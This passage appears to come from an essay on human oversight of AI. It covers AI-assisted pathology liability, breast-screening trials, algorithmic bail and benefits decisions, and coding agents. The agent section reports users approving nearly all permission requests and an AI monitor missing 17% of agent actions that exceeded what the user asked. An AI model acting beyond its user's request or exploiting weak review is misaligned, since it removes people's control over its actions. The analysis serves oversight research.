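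In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received AI advice about a drug dose. When the AI advised standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it advised unusual care, they did not judge the doctor more favourably for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

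Agreeing with the AI also carries legal risk. A patient who has needless surgery after a false cancer diagnosis can sue too. In the radiology experiment, having made the same mistake as the AI gave the radiologist little protection unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed anything. If stored records show that a pathologist dropped a correct first opinion after seeing a wrong AI output, the patient's lawyer can argue that the pathologist knew the right answer.

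The safest response to a disputed focus is usually to get more evidence. A pathologist who orders a stain, finds basal cells and records the result can reject the AI tool's flag with little legal risk. Liability may therefore encourage extra stains and second opinions more than blind agreement with the tool. This is good for patients when the doubt is real, but doing it for every false alert would be expensive. Extra stains also do not help with borderline grades. A written rule on which differences need a second opinion would give pathologists some legal protection in those cases, provided the laboratory follows it.

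To prove what a pathologist saw, a laboratory would need to keep the original AI output for as long as the patient could still bring a claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short, since patients often sue years after a biopsy. Deleting the output once the report is signed would remove evidence that could defend the pathologist as well as evidence against them. American laboratories must keep the slides for ten years, so an expert could run the software on them again, but a newer version or another scanner might give a different result.

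## Whether the same workflow would suit oversight in other fields

The pathology workflow depends on several conditions. The pathologist can judge a slide before seeing the AI's answer. The slide and the tissue block stay in the laboratory, so a colleague can look again, and a stain can often show whether a doubtful focus is cancer. The reviewers have years of training, treatment waits for the report, and a named person signs it. Other fields meet only some of these conditions:

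| Condition | Prostate pathology | Breast screening | Benefits and bail | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges first | In a second read | In some designs | Rarely | Rarely |
| Evidence stays available | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes for code, less so for websites |
| A test can settle it | Often for cancer, not for grade | Yes, but only for women called back | Seldom | Often for code |
| Trained reviewers | Yes | Yes | Varies | Varies |
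| Time before action | Days | Days | Sometimes minutes | Seconds, unless the agent has to wait |
| A named person signs | Yes | Yes | Usually | Varies |

Researchers have tested parts of the workflow on a large scale in breast screening. For oversight of public decisions and AI agents, the comparison with pathology is mostly an analogy.

### Breast screening

In Britain, two trained readers examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel arbitrates. Screening programmes had this procedure for disagreements long before AI, and researchers can study what happens when software takes one reader's place.

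#### What arbitration loses

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with AI, using stored mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision and had 22 readers arbitrate in pairs. For comparison, the same readers also arbitrated cases from the ordinary workflow with two human readers. The researchers knew which women had cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The AI tool came from Google, which employed several of the researchers.

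The AI workflow flagged about 70 more women with cancer than the human workflow before arbitration, but only about nine more afterward. The arbitrating pairs overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, but also on 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls. Final sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two human readers, within the study's margin of five percentage points.

About 25 decisions to overrule a recall were correct for each one that was mistaken. Even so, about 3.9% of the women whose recalls were overruled had cancer within the follow-up period, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. A screening centre could invite these women back early instead of recalling them immediately or making them wait three years. Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up for some groups as a possible use of AI.

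Not all of the 93 decisions were clear mistakes. Eighty of the cancers were found only after the screening round, either through symptoms (interval cancers) or at the next screen. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. A pair that found nothing at a misplaced mark was right about that mark, even though the woman had cancer.

Replacing a reader also moved some of the work to arbitration. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read, but their published counts seem to give a saving of about a third at each centre under the same assumption.

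#### Whether panels discount the AI

The arbitrators in London knew which opinion came from the AI. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD suggests that this matters. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists in the trial read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a flag from either of them or from the AI sent the case to a consensus discussion.

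AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that, among nearly 55,000 women, panels recalled 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist and 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.5 cancers per 100 flags from a single radiologist and 1.0 per 100 from the AI. The panels were about a third as likely to act on an AI flag, although it was about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis.

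This looks like distrust of the software, but the trial's researchers point out that the AI may have flagged signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. Follow-up of the women who were not recalled should help show how many cancers the panels dismissed. The trial revealed the pattern because it kept each reader's opinion separate from the AI's.

#### Alerts after a first read

The German study PRAIM used an alert much like the one in the American workflow for Paige Prostate. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" that appears only if a radiologist has called a mammogram normal and the software rates it highly suspicious. The radiologist then sees the suspicious area and must accept or reject the suggestion.

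Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though the other radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. A cancer among the 1,156 rejected alerts would have been found only if the other radiologist flagged it or the woman was diagnosed later.

The AI group had a cancer detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, and a similar recall rate. Radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustment. Their first opinions were also not fully independent of the software, because it had already tagged 59% of the mammograms as normal, and a missing tag suggested that a mammogram might be abnormal.

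A threshold chosen in one place may not suit another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found that AI lowered recall rates in some programmes and raised them in others, apparently because thresholds and arbitration differed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the threshold of Google's tool needed recalibrating when researchers ran it on live cases at 12 British sites, without affecting care.

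#### Good results without a locked opinion

In MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, AI assigned each mammogram to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas for them. Readers did not lock in a first opinion before seeing the AI's output. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that readers found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading under this design.

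There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) gives the ratio of the two rates as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the reduction could be due to chance. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. A screening programme appears able to get good results without asking readers to record their own assessment before seeing the AI's. But without that step, it has no record of how often the AI changed their minds, or in which direction.

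A British trial, EDITH, should provide a better comparison. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial will randomly assign clinic days to ordinary double reading, to AI that checks the mammogram after one human reader, or to AI that sorts the mammograms first and shows its result to the readers. Human arbitrators will settle disagreements in all three groups, and the researchers will measure how often they are needed. The main analysis will compare each AI design only with ordinary reading, but researchers could also use the data to test whether it matters that the human judges first.

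### Benefits and criminal risk scores

A pathologist who disagrees with an AI tool can order another stain, but officials who override a risk score have no equivalent test and often never learn whether they were right. If a judge detains a defendant whom the software rated as low risk, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. A wrongly refused benefit may come to light, but only if the claimant appeals.

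Some officials hardly ever override the software. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer-scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, Jędrzej Niklas reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019. The rate alone doesn't show that the clerks were wrong to agree, but it is hard to believe that a short questionnaire sorted more than 99% of people correctly.

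Overriding an algorithm more often does not necessarily improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who could depart from a risk tool's recommendation. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the study used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, since lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter ones would detain. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better.

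A child-welfare hotline is a more encouraging example. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault made a risk tool show some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had information from the call and other records, so they could judge the case without relying on the score.

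Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks such successes are a poor basis for policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and that as a result the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. According to Hindi's *Green* (2025), he has also pointed out that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

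He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Hospitals could learn from requiring this evidence, since the safety case for Paige Prostate had no data on how often pathologists fail to catch the software's errors.

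Green's argument is strongest against policies that only put a person at the end of the process. It applies less to a system that measures its overseers' performance, as ScreenTrustCAD did. But a court that wanted to measure its judges this way would have to find out which of their overrides were right, and the bail study shows how much statistical work that takes.

### AI agents that write code or act online

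AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. Many ask the user to approve steps that could do damage. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so careful users would also have approved most of them. Like pathologists' override rates, the approval rate doesn't show whether people reviewed carefully or clicked automatically.

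The volume of requests makes careful review difficult. Suppose an AI agent asks a user to approve 200 actions a day, and one in 2,000 is dangerous. A user who refuses 7% of them will refuse 140 in ten days, but on average only one dangerous request will have appeared in that time. The user gets very little practice at recognising the dangerous requests that the approval step is meant to catch.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let its coding agent, Claude Code, run without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of checking everything, but the figures don't show whether they stopped the agent at the right moments.

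Software can also do some of the checking. Anthropic built an automatic mode in which a second model reviews risky actions and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user asked for. In the company's tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. This mode resembles an alert rule in pathology, except that both the worker and the first checker are AI models, which may miss the same errors.

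Finished code is easier to review than single actions. It stays available, other programmers can read it, and automated tests can settle some disputes about whether it works. Skilled reviewers often reject it. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced developers working on projects they knew well accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Models have improved greatly since then, so that rate is probably out of date, but they also produce longer and more complex changes, which take more skill to check.

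A developer can't easily write a whole program before looking at the agent's version, so a locked first opinion would have to take a different form. The developer could write down what the program must do, and the tests it must pass, before the agent starts. For online actions, the agent could prepare an email or a payment and wait for approval. The user would then have time to review it before it is sent, as pathologists have time before anyone acts on a diagnosis. Both ideas are analogies with the second read, and the pathology experiments provide no evidence that they would work.

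### When a human and AI together beat the better of the two

Adding a human reviewer does not always improve on the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

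People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. Tasks where they created something, such as text, showed a small average gain that could be due to chance.

The same pattern appears in the earlier example of 1,000 invented pathology cases, where the AI alone was right in 93% of cases and the pathologist working with it was right in 92.5%. As AI tools become more accurate, more human reviewers will make the results less accurate than the AI's alone, unless they get better at choosing when to overrule it.

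However, an average score can hide what the human contributes. In the study of Google's mammography tool at five British screening services, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%. In the London study, the first reader, the AI and the arbitrators together reached 49.2% and 96.8%. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different groups of women, but it suggests that human involvement would prevent about 25 unnecessary recalls per 1,000 women and miss almost one more cancer. Whether this is better than using the AI alone depends on how much a programme values avoiding those recalls relative to finding that cancer.

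The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, before AI agents were in wide use. They also measured task performance, but human oversight has other purposes, such as stopping a rare disaster or giving a patient someone who can explain the decision. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they reliably prevented the worst errors. Showing that they do would require separate evidence, because rare disasters barely affect an average.

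### How much of the workflow transfers

Supporters of the pathology model can point to tests of several of its parts outside pathology, but not of all of them:

| Practice | What studies have tested | Where it is still an analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate first opinion | It exposed how panels treat AI flags in breast screening | Bail, benefits and agents |
| Defined trigger for a second look | Radiologists found cancers after alerts in PRAIM | Approval rules for agents |
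| Expert arbitration | It removed most false AI recalls in the London study, along with some correct ones | Disputed scores in public decisions |
| Written reason for overruling | No experiment in pathology seems to have isolated its effect | Everywhere |
| Majority vote | It reduced both kinds of reliance error in counting dividing cells | Other visual searches |

Gu and colleagues suggest that voting could also help people search X-ray scans for explosives or satellite images for disaster damage. The X-ray use is plausible because security staff can settle the question by opening the bag, much as pathologists can by using a stain. But three people would have to look at each scan while passengers wait.

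Critics of the workflow have good evidence that it works less well at high volume. Even in breast screening, which has trained readers and an established procedure, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations in London concerned women without cancer. Articulate Pro required adjudication for 37% of its cases, and a software company could not review an AI agent's actions at that rate.

The company could still adjudicate a few cases. The earlier rule for alerts, which compares the chance and harm of an error with the burden of a review, would favour human review of actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending money. The company could check a random sample of the rest, as a laboratory can with cases where the AI tool and the pathologist agree.

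Neither measure helps much when the reviewer can't recognise an error and has no test, such as a stain, to reveal it. Code has tests, though they catch only the faults someone thought to test for. A bail decision has no comparable test, so a locked opinion and a written reason would document the disagreement without showing who was right. For such decisions, Green's demand for evidence before adoption seems a better safeguard than a more elaborate procedure for each case.
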